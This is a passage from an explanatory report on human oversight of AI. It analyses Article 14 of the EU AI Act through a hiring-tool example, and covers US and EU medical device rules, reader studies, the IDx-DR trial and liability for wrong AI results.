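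Article 22 of the GDPR could still make those 900 rejections unlawful, because losing a job opportunity can significantly affect someone and no human took part. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in a joint opinion that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could help ensure compliance with Article 22, but Laux and Ruschemeier warn against assuming that it will. In SCHUFA, the court considered how far the final decision depended on the score, while the AI Act's oversight requirements concern how the provider designed the system and how the deployer staffed it. A trained recruiter who understands automation bias may still follow the score almost every time, and the decisions could then count as solely automated.

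Baum and Laux think a well-prepared overseer under Article 14 may protect people better than the human reviewer Article 22 seems to require, who could be a clerk who approves everything. This is plausible when errors form patterns that someone watching the system can spot. It is less convincing for a single odd error among 900 rejections, which the recruiter will find only if she happens to open that file.

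Some compliance guides add requirements that the article doesn't contain. A checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has an item on whether a human "remains in control of individual decision-making processes". An employer that took this literally would have a recruiter decide every case. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes Article 14 as requiring "meaningful human control" and as leaving ultimate responsibility with human operators. The article uses neither phrase and makes nobody answerable for a particular result. If the chain wrote into the recruiter's contract that she was responsible for every rejection, it might believe it had complied, but the contract would give her none of the five abilities. The tests that the second paper proposes, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time, are closer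 to the text.

The list in Article 14(4) fits AI agents less well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the article's general standard functional and relatively non-prescriptive, but argues that the list assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. An agent that finds candidates, writes to them and books interviews may take dozens of steps before the recruiter reads the first message. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes limits that people set in advance, such as a ban on sending rejections. It argues that if watching and reacting is not effective enough for agents, the word "effectively" obliges providers to design for such limits too. These limits could not replace the override and the stop button, because Article 14(4) still lists both.

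### From the provider's design to the deployer's staff

The provider passes on much of what the recruiter needs through its instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain, including:

- the system's expected accuracy and the circumstances known to affect it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
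- the human oversight measures, with any technical aids for interpreting outputs
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

If the software company knows that its scores are less accurate for applicants with foreign degrees and doesn't tell the recruiter, the recruiter has no particular reason to check those applicants' scores.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The supermarket chain must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It remains free to organise its own staff, so it may choose the recruiter and her hours, but she must have the authority to reverse a rejection.

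Article 26(5) also requires the chain to monitor the tool. If the chain has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. So nobody has to approve individual outputs, but a deployer that learns of a serious problem has to stop using the tool. The monitoring duty is easier for banks and other financial institutions, which meet it by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

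The EU weakened a related duty in July 2026. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They now only have to take measures to support it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so a deployer could lawfully have a poorly informed workforce but would still need a competent overseer.

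Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for a period suited to its purpose and at least six months. An applicant who complains after eight months may find the record gone. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the duty to log and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. An entry reading "application 4117, score 38, rejected 02:14" doesn't show whether the recruiter could have seen why the score was low or reversed the rejection before the applicant heard. Even a much more detailed record would only be evidence of oversight, and keeping one would not fulfil the duty to oversee.

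Breaching the provider's duties in Article 16 or the deployer's in Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a chain with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Article 14 is not on the list of provisions that carry fines, but Article 16(a) obliges providers to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. The list doesn't cover the recruiter's own conduct either. The Act holds the provider and the deployer responsible for whether she is able to oversee the system and intervene.

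### Who is in breach when oversight fails

Suppose the tool gives a well-qualified pharmacist a score of 31 because it failed to read her Brazilian degree certificate, and she never gets an interview. Whether anyone has breached the Act depends on why the recruiter didn't correct the score.

If she understood the tool, had time to look, opened the file and still wrongly let the rejection stand, probably neither company is in breach. Both gave her what the Act requires, and the Act does not require her to be right. A rule that made the chain answerable for wrongful rejections would hold it responsible here. The position also changes if she misses most such errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias, when it occurs, could be evidence that a company failed in its duty to make overseers aware of it. Once the chain knows that the tool regularly rejects people with foreign degrees,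 it may also have to suspend the tool under Article 26(5).

If the interface showed the score but not the failure to read the certificate, the software company is probably in breach, because she could neither detect the malfunction nor interpret the score. The chain has done nothing wrong initially, but it would be in breach if the instructions told it to switch on a panel of warnings and it did not, or if its recruiters reported the problem and it kept using the system.

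Or she may have lacked time or authority. If the chain gives her 30 minutes to check 600 rejections, she has three seconds for each. If only a regional manager can reverse a rejection, and he never replies, she has no authority at all. Article 26(2) requires authority, so the chain clearly breaches it in the second case. The article doesn't mention time, but "the necessary support" seems broad enough to include it, since nobody can review a rejection competently in three seconds.

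The software company may share the blame for the lack of time. If its only oversight measure was an instruction to reread every rejected application, and no employer with that many applicants could do so, the company did not identify a measure "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes questions about whether such measures are feasible and whether the provider and deployer have a way to refine them as new risks appear.

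Responsibility is harder to assign when the causes are mixed. A recruiter may follow a bad score partly because the screen shows it in large red type and partly because she is rushed. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that it is unclear how to distinguish a breach of the provider's duty on automation bias from a breach of the deployer's duty under Article 26(2). Each company will blame the other, but both duties can be breached at once, so an authority that found both a misleading screen and an impossible workload could fine both companies.

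### Must providers reduce automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system, known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They disagree with a narrow reading that the provider only has to warn people, which it could do with a paragraph in the manual.

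They argue that providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning isn't effective if it changes nobody's behaviour. As possible examples, they cite proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in US courts, including on-screen reminders, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that could reveal a pattern over many decisions.

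The wording counts against them. The drafters wrote that overseers must be able to interpret, override and stop the system, but for automation bias they wrote only "remain aware". The legislative history helps both sides. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already mentioned the bias. An opinion of the European Parliament cited experiments on it and called for safe design, training and other safeguards to "overcome" it, but the preamble to the final Act leaves that passage out. The opinion could be evidence of the provision's purpose, or the omission could show that legislators considered a stronger duty and declined to enact it.

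Another objection is that the provider controls only some of the causes. Based on the psychological literature that Laux and Ruschemeier review, the causes divide roughly as follows.

| Cause of automation bias | What the provider can do | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| How the system presents information | Design the interface | Use the settings the provider offers |
| Knowledge of the bias | Explain it in the instructions | Train the overseers |
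| Workload and complexity of the task | Simplify the task on screen | Set quotas and staffing |
| Tiredness | Very little | Arrange shifts and breaks |
| The overseer's own traits, such as conscientiousness | Nothing | Select suitable people |
| Whether she must account for her decisions | Very little | Decide whom she answers to |

Only the provider has an express duty about automation bias, yet the deployer controls more of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier would correct this by reading Articles 14 and 26 together. They argue that if legislators thought the bias important enough to name, the "competence" and "training" that a deployer must secure under Article 26(2) should include awareness of it, at least where the deployer can influence the causes. They call this reading plausible but don't claim that the text compels it.

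Proof is also difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely shows that bias produced it. Psychologists normally detect the bias by experiment, but re-enacting the recruiter's work for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that authorities would have to rely on experts who review her working conditions, including the warnings she received and the times recorded for her decisions. A string of three-second approvals would suggest inattention but wouldn't show whether the screen or the quota caused it.

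Someone also has to know the right result to say that the recruiter was wrong to follow the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker in which the provider of a hiring tool sets its own fairness test: each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the tool fails the test. The recruiter could still reasonably decide that the selection was fair, because one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law relies less on such ratios than on context. If she lets the list stand, nobody can easily tell whether she over-relied on the tool or judged for herself.

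Finally, a provider could design an interface that urges the recruiter to doubt the score so often that she makes more false overrides. The chain would then end up with a worse selection, and a better applicant may lose an interview. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even after seeing that it is more accurate than a human. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission reflects a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error. But a single unexplained clause may be too little evidence that the drafters made this choice deliberately.

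Most of these objections are weaker if the duty covers only what the provider controls and authorities assess it by testing the design, not by reconstructing one recruiter's state of mind. The software company can't know how many files the chain will give her. But it can ask a group of recruiters to use its screen on applications that contain planted errors, and see whether they catch more errors when the score stays hidden until they have read the file. It can count false overrides in the same trial. Laux and Ruschemeier mention empirical testing as a possible "gold standard", though they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

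The objection based on the wording still holds. A regulator seeking to penalise a provider for an interface that encourages over-reliance would have a stronger case under Article 14(1), which requires effective oversight, than under the clause on awareness. The provider could still dispute what was "appropriate and proportionate", and no court can settle the matter until the article applies.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point to systems that escape Article 14. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide, before sale and without prior review by an authority, that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Yet automation bias can lead people to change a sound assessment after seeing the system's suggestion, so a system that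 supposedly only supports them may decide the result. The gap is limited because Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, which the tool for scoring job applicants almost certainly does.

### Standards and guidelines

Providers will look to technical standards for more exact requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing prEN 18229-1, a draft that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, gives the delay in preparing the standards as one of its main reasons.

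Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard on oversight to refer to the "state of research" on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on its causes and remedies. As a cheaper alternative to testing every system, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Referring to current research would let the duty change with the evidence, which is sensible because the evidence is so unsettled. It would also make compliance less predictable for a small software company that employs no psychologists.

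The Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and consulted on them until June 23, 2026. According to Bauer, who still described them as a draft in September, they address the use of a token human to avoid the rules. Under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot actually overturn its output. This deals with a recruiter who lacks authority better than with one who could overturn the output but never does, which is the case that worries Laux and Ruschemeier.

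By August 1, 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines to help companies apply the Act to AI in regulated products, including how to combine the Act's requirements with existing risk management. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on human oversight under Article 14. It may help companies prepare, but a national guideline can't provide the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

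Guidance matters here partly because outsiders can't observe the ability that Article 14 requires. Bauer argues that a regulator can see whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she could step in, and that evidence of these steps is a poor substitute for evidence of that ability. He is right about routine inspections, but an authority would learn much more from a trial with planted errors, and a standard could specify how to run one.

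### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to Annex III uses on August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
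| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The dates apply to the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as the provider's. Besides the late standards, the regulation cites delays in setting up national authorities and, in its preamble, late guidance. It states that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The delay makes some sense, because a software company that designed its interface in 2026 would have had to guess what "effectively overseen" meant and might have had to redesign the interface a year later. But the delay hurts people like the pharmacist, who in the meantime must rely on other laws, such as the GDPR and the rules against discrimination. Bauer adds that until late 2027, only a contract between the companies can settle whether the human fallback is real.

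The requirements don't apply to a system if a unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. If the software company sells its tool to one customer in November 2027, it may keep selling the same tool in 2029 without meeting Article 14, although the Act has a separate rule for systems that public authorities use. This gives providers a reason to release products just before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them, even where a redesign would make oversight easier. Software companies may find it hard to avoid redesigns for long, since a hiring tool that never changes will soon fall behind its competitors.

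Parts of Article 14 may never apply directly to AI in regulated products. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already provides at least equivalent protection, and it may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 to that extent. The main scheme no longer covers machinery at all, and the Commission is to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The scheme still covers medical devices, so their makers will have to comply with both the AI Act and the device rules unless the Commission decides that the two overlap.

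## Medical devices: who decides, and what the maker must prove

Article 14 won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, but device law already shapes the human's role. It starts from the use the maker declares for a product, which US law calls the intended use and EU law the intended purpose. The declaration covers who will use the product, on which patients and for what, so it defines the human's role. That role largely determines what the maker has to prove before selling the product.

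Suppose a company has software that finds signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It could sell the software to eye specialists, who would use it to mark suspicious spots and then read the photographs themselves. Or it could sell the same code to a family doctor's practice where nobody can read such photographs, to identify which patients the staff should refer. Specialists may correct the software's mistakes or copy them, so the company has to test how well they read photographs when using it. Nobody in the family practice would correct a mistake, so there the company has to show that the software is accurate on its own.

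In the US, some software that only advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, so its maker doesn't have to prove anything to the regulator.

| What the maker sells | The human's role | What the maker must usually show US regulators before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with reasons that a clinician can check | Makes the decision, using the advice as one input | Nothing, if the software meets four legal criteria |
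| Help with reading an image | Reads the image, with the software's marks or scores | That readers perform better with the software |
| A result that no specialist reads | Takes the image and acts on the result | That the result is accurate by itself |

### When advice is not a device

Congress created the exclusion for advice in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision-support software falls outside device regulation if it meets all four of these criteria:

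- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, rather than a patient, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
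- Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that ranks head scans for a radiologist fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it would be a device no matter how well it explained its rankings.

The fourth criterion concerns human oversight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the US, interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on January 29, 2026. The guidance recommends that makers tell the clinician what the software is for, which patient data it uses, and how the developers built and validated it. The software should also show the clinician what is relevant to the particular patient, including any missing data. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker may enable review in another way.

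One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It meets the criterion because it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them and indicates which expected data it could not find. Another example is software that uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest what to do after a mammogram. The FDA classes this software as a device because clinicians can't find out which information from the record it uses or which variables most influenced its suggestions. They are told that its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but they also don't learn enough about the training and validation data to judge whether the results would hold for their own patients.

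These criteria concern whether a clinician could review the recommendation. In the kidney example, the FDA says she "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines, but no one has to check whether that is true in a real clinic. Even if the doctors there accept the first treatment on the list every time, within five seconds, the software is still not a device. The FDA notes that makers may need to test usability "in some cases", but such a test would show what clinicians can do with the software before it goes on sale, not what they do with it a year later. Because software outside device regulation needs no authorisation, makers normally apply the criteria themselves, and the FDA may never see the product.

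The US weapons directive similarly requires a design that "allows" human judgment, but a weapon that meets this requirement must still undergo testing. Under the FDA's rule, a maker whose software meets the criterion does not have to prove that it works.

A reasonable argument for this is that a doctor who consults a textbook is in much the same position, and nobody expects the FDA to authorise textbooks. The comparison works well when the software matches a patient to a published guideline, because the doctor can look up the guideline and apply it herself. It works less well for a statistical model with hundreds of variables, because even full disclosure may not let her recognise wrong advice for a particular patient.

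The FDA recognises that people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when a decision is urgent. It therefore holds that software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its suggestions. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke from details like weight, smoking and blood pressure can be exempt from regulation as a device. The FDA does regulate software that predicts this risk over the next 24 hours, as well as alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

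Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has never explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The limit also depends on the kind of decision but not on the doctor's workload. A decision about cholesterol tablets can wait a week, but a doctor with a six-minute appointment may not look at the software's reasons at all.

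The 2026 revision moved the limit on time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth, which Covington thinks made little practical difference. A more important change affects software that gives a single recommendation. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Software that gives a single recommendation is still formally a device, but the FDA now chooses not to enforce the rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

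The change makes sense when only one option is good, since adding bad ones to the list wouldn't help the doctor. But a list gives the doctor something to compare, and a single answer is easier to accept without thinking. The maker also judges first whether other options are appropriate, which is part of what the doctor was supposed to decide.

### Testing readers with and without the software

When software helps someone read an image, the FDA often expects a multi-reader, multi-case study. Several clinicians read the same cases with and without the software, and the researchers compare both sets of readings with the true diagnoses, which they know from biopsies or later follow-up.

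Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious areas on mammograms and scores how likely the examination is to show cancer. The FDA cleared it in 2018. Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography*, had 14 radiologists read 240 examinations twice, once with Transpara and once without. The readings were at least four weeks apart so that the radiologists would be unlikely to remember the cases. Of the women, 100 had cancer, 40 had been called back for further tests but did not have cancer, and 100 had normal results.

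| Average across the 14 radiologists | Without Transpara | With Transpara |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers identified (sensitivity) | 83% | 86% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 77% | 79% |
| Area under the curve | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reading time per examination | 146 seconds | 149 seconds |

The area under the curve is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen examination with cancer than to a randomly chosen examination without it. A reader who guesses would score 0.5, and a perfect reader would score 1. The improvements in this measure and in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the improvement in specificity was just short of statistical significance.

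A study like this needs many readers as well as many cases. The variance of the estimated benefit is roughly *a*/*R* + *c*/*C* + *e*/(*RC*), where *R* is the number of readers and *C* is the number of cases. The benefit's variation between readers is *a*, its variation between cases is *c*, and the remaining variation is *e*. Doubling the number of mammograms halves the second and third terms but doesn't change the first. A company that tested one radiologist on 10,000 mammograms would learn a lot about how the software affects that radiologist, but little about its effect on others who might buy it.

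Reader studies measure how well the person and the software perform together, which is much closer to what matters for patients than the software's accuracy alone. They are less useful for judging oversight, because an average gain doesn't show whether the software also made radiologists miss cancers they would have caught without it. An average gain of three cancers per hundred could mean that the radiologists found three more and missed none because of the software, or that they found six more and missed three because Transpara had not marked them.

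Conditions in the study also differed from ordinary work. About 42 percent of the women had cancer, compared with roughly 5 in 1,000 at a routine screening, so the radiologists had more reason to stay alert. They knew no patient's care depended on their readings. The software was new to them, so the study could not detect habits that might form after a year of seeing mostly correct marks.

Transpara alone had an area under the curve of 0.89, the same as the average for radiologists who used it. The study therefore doesn't show that the combination was better than the software alone. It also doesn't show that the radiologists added nothing, since a single measure may not distinguish between different kinds of mistakes. The radiologist remains in the process because ScreenPoint sells the product as an aid to one. To sell it as a replacement, the company would need to declare a different intended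 use and produce different evidence.

### IDx-DR, a system that decides alone

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the eye that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore.

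*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the study on which the FDA partly relied. The trial ran from January to July 2017 in ten US primary care practices and enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The practices' own staff photographed the patients' eyes. None had done this before, and each received four hours of training.

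The researchers compared IDx-DR's results with a much better examination than the practices could offer. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of each retina, and three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures without seeing its results. The company paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

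The researchers could compare IDx-DR's result with the Wisconsin grading for 819 people. Of these, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, the level at which a specialist should see them. The system detected 173 of the 198 and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people and wrongly flagged 65.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |
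| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Higher level set in advance | 85% | 82.5% |

These estimates differ slightly from the raw counts because the researchers used a statistical model, partly to correct for recruiting extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR exceeded the higher levels. Both estimates did, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends well below 85 percent. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the system detects more than 75 percent of cases, but weaker evidence that it detects more than 85 percent.

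These figures leave out two groups. Forty people had no completed grading from Wisconsin. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent, still above the level the trial had to rule out. For another 33 people, IDx-DR reported that the photographs were too poor to use, and ten of these people had more than mild retinopathy. Reporting that the photographs are unusable is safe only if the practice then sends the patient to a specialist.

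IDx-DR reads the image autonomously, but people still take part afterwards. An eye specialist examines everyone it flags, so she can correct the 65 false alarms before anyone receives treatment. No specialist examines the people it clears, so the 25 whom it missed would normally wait until their next annual test. This is why Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the measure of patient safety. The system did flag all 16 people with the most advanced and dangerous form of the disease.

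Requiring a specialist to confirm each negative result might not be much of a safeguard. The paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes with an instrument detected only 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. The comparison is rough, because those studies had different patients and a specialist who reads photographs may do better. The practices also had no specialist to ask. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye examinations they should, so for many of them the alternative to IDx-DR was no examination.

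Unlike IDx-DR, a specialist can notice problems she is not looking for. Six people in the trial had an enlarged area of the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag them. This wasn't an error by the trial's standard, because the system's intended use covers only diabetic eye disease. A patient who gets a negative result may not realize that it doesn't rule out other eye diseases.

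The trial's results apply to the camera and its operators as well as to the software. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new trial that the company ran in eight practices in 2023, when it adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. Other companies have run similar studies. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

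### Human factors validation

An accurate device can still hurt someone who uses it wrongly. Human factors validation tests whether the intended users can operate the finished device safely. The FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), relies on three ideas.

- **Representative users.** The participants should resemble the people who will really use the device, and should receive only the training that those people would get. The maker's own employees don't count. If nurses and doctors will use the device differently, the maker tests both groups, with at least 15 people in each.
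- **Critical tasks.** These are tasks that could cause serious harm if someone did them wrongly or not at all. Harm includes poor medical care, so a missed diagnosis qualifies.
- **Use errors.** A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that the maker did not expect and that leads to a result the user did not expect. It must be at least potentially harmful, and a fault in the device can't be the only cause.

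The human's role determines which tasks are critical. With IDx-DR, staff need to photograph both eyes, attach the pictures to the right patient and act on the result. They don't judge the retina, so nobody tests their ability to do so. The FDA's classification rule for this type of software requires makers to test how the training programme affects users' performance. With Transpara, the radiologist judges the image, so the critical tasks include looking at parts of the mammogram the software has not marked.

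Participants work through realistic tasks while the maker's staff watch. Afterwards the staff ask them about every error and near miss. The maker has to find out why each serious error happened, then change the design or explain why it cannot reduce the risk further. The test has no pass mark, so if three of 15 nurses attach a photograph to the wrong patient because two names look alike on the screen, the maker should redesign the screen, even though the other 12 made no mistake.

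A test with 15 people is likely to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If a share *p* of all users would make a particular error during the test, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵. That chance is 79 percent if one user in ten would make the error, but only 14 percent if one in a hundred would. The test also can't measure precisely how often an error occurs. If three of the 15 people make it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent.

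It is less clear whether automation bias counts as a use error. Suppose the software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist, who would have seen it unaided, reports a normal mammogram. The software's mistake wasn't the only cause, so the definition appears to cover her decision too. The test will reveal such errors only if it includes cases that the software gets wrong. Otherwise, the maker will learn whether radiologists can operate the software, but not whether they notice its mistakes.

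### Who answers for a wrong result

When software gives advice, the clinician is usually responsible for the decision. Under US malpractice law, a doctor is liable if she injures a patient by providing worse care than a reasonable doctor would. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this rule to AI advice. A doctor who gives the standard treatment is generally not liable, even if the software correctly recommended something better. She may be liable if she follows the software's advice to depart from standard treatment and the patient is injured.

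Suppose software recommends five times the usual dose of a blood thinner. If the doctor prescribes it and the patient bleeds, the software's recommendation alone isn't enough to defend her. If she prescribes the usual dose and the patient has a stroke that the higher dose would have prevented, she is probably not liable. Price and his co-authors conclude that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already planned to do. This discourages doctors from following dangerous advice, but it also means patients miss some of the benefit when the software's advice is better than current practice.

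The FDA's fourth criterion may add to the doctor's burden. A maker that displays the basis for its software's recommendations helps the software avoid device regulation, and with it the need to prove that the software works. The display also lets an injured patient's lawyer argue that a careful doctor would have read the explanation and noticed the mistake. The doctor then has a duty that she may have no time to perform. The patient might still sue the maker, but the doctor is the more obvious target.

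When an autonomous system makes a mistake, there may be no doctor who could have caught it. IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, exists because family doctors who rely on it cannot read the photographs themselves. Holding such a doctor answerable for a missed case would put the liability on someone who could not have detected the error.

The American Medical Association, the largest association of US doctors, adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems "must accept this liability" when it arises directly from a system failure or a misdiagnosis. It reasoned that developers are best placed to manage the risk, and asked them to carry medical liability insurance and to accept the liability in their agreements with users. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, made a similar proposal with Danny Tobey and Danton Char in *Lessons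 Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020). Under their proposal, the maker of an autonomous system would answer for harm caused by its diagnoses if the clinic used it properly, while doctors would remain responsible when software only assists them.

The company has put this into practice with contracts that place liability on itself instead of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes these contracts as "innovative but exceptional". They suited doctors, who had an interest in passing liability to someone else, and the company, which needed to persuade cautious practices to buy an unfamiliar product. The argument for maker liability is still good, because only the maker can retrain the software. The maker also has results from many practices, whereas one family doctor might not see enough missed cases in a career to notice a pattern.

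The promise doesn't cover a clinic that uses the system on the wrong patients, or one that receives a positive result and never makes the referral. A contract between the maker and the clinic also can't stop a patient from suing the clinic, which would then have to recover the money from the maker. If the maker has gone bankrupt and its insurance doesn't pay, the clinic bears the loss.

Makers may also choose the human's role to limit their own liability. A company whose software performs as well as a specialist could sell it as an autonomous system, run a trial like the one for IDx-DR and accept responsibility for its mistakes. Or it could sell the same software as an aid, with a label advising doctors to use their own judgment, and leave most of the liability with them. The second option is cheaper for the company, but may be worse for patients if doctors have stopped using their own judgment.

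### Use error and Article 14 in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no counterpart to the independent-review exclusion. Software that provides information for decisions about an individual's diagnosis or treatment is generally a device, and its risk class requires approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. The software that lists treatments for kidney failure could go on sale in the US without any review, but in Europe its maker would probably have to submit clinical evidence, even though a doctor can check the reasons behind its list.

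Annex I of the MDR requires makers to reduce the risks of use error, including, "as far as possible", those that come from the device's ergonomic features and from the environment in which people will use it. Makers must also consider the intended users' knowledge, training and experience. If inexperienced nurses will use a device on a noisy ward, its maker must therefore account for the mistakes they might make there, even if an expert in a quiet office would not make them.

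Annex I also ranks the remedies. Makers should first remove the risk through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which clearly requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. If a maker knows that radiologists copy the software's score whenever they see it first, and it could hide the score until they have read the image, a paragraph in the manual would not be enough under the MDR. It is less certain that the MDR covers over-reliance unrelated to the screen, such as trust that builds up after months of correct results, because that is hard to describe as an ergonomic feature.

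The MDR still treats some use errors as problems with the device after it goes on sale. The regulation's definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", and makers must report serious incidents to the authorities. A maker that blames a death on a careless nurse may therefore still have to report it if a confusing screen contributed to the nurse's mistake.

Article 14 will apply to many of the same products. Device makers had lobbied for AI in their products to be regulated only under device law, and the European Parliament voted for a version of this on March 26, 2026, according to Medical Device Network. The national governments in the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and the trade association MedTech Europe attributes the outcome to their position. Only a narrow group of low-risk devices, which makers may certify themselves, is likely to fall outside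 Article 14, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that under the 2026 amendments, AI that only improves a device's convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. This exclusion might cover AI that predicts when a scanner needs servicing, but it would not cover software that diagnoses patients, because that software is itself the device.

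Article 14 does not ban a system like IDx-DR, because it doesn't require anyone to approve each result. A nurse who can't read a retinal photograph could still do much of an overseer's job, such as referring a patient who complains of blurred vision despite a negative result, or stopping the testing if every photograph that morning came back as unusable. But she could not tell from the photograph alone that a particular negative result was wrong. If "effective" oversight required someone who could, the practice would need an eye specialist, and the system would lose its purpose. A more sensible reading is that the overseer must be able to reduce the risks in ways that suit the intended use, while the clinical trial provides the evidence on individual results.

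| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by users | The maker reduces the risk, through design first | The provider enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias |
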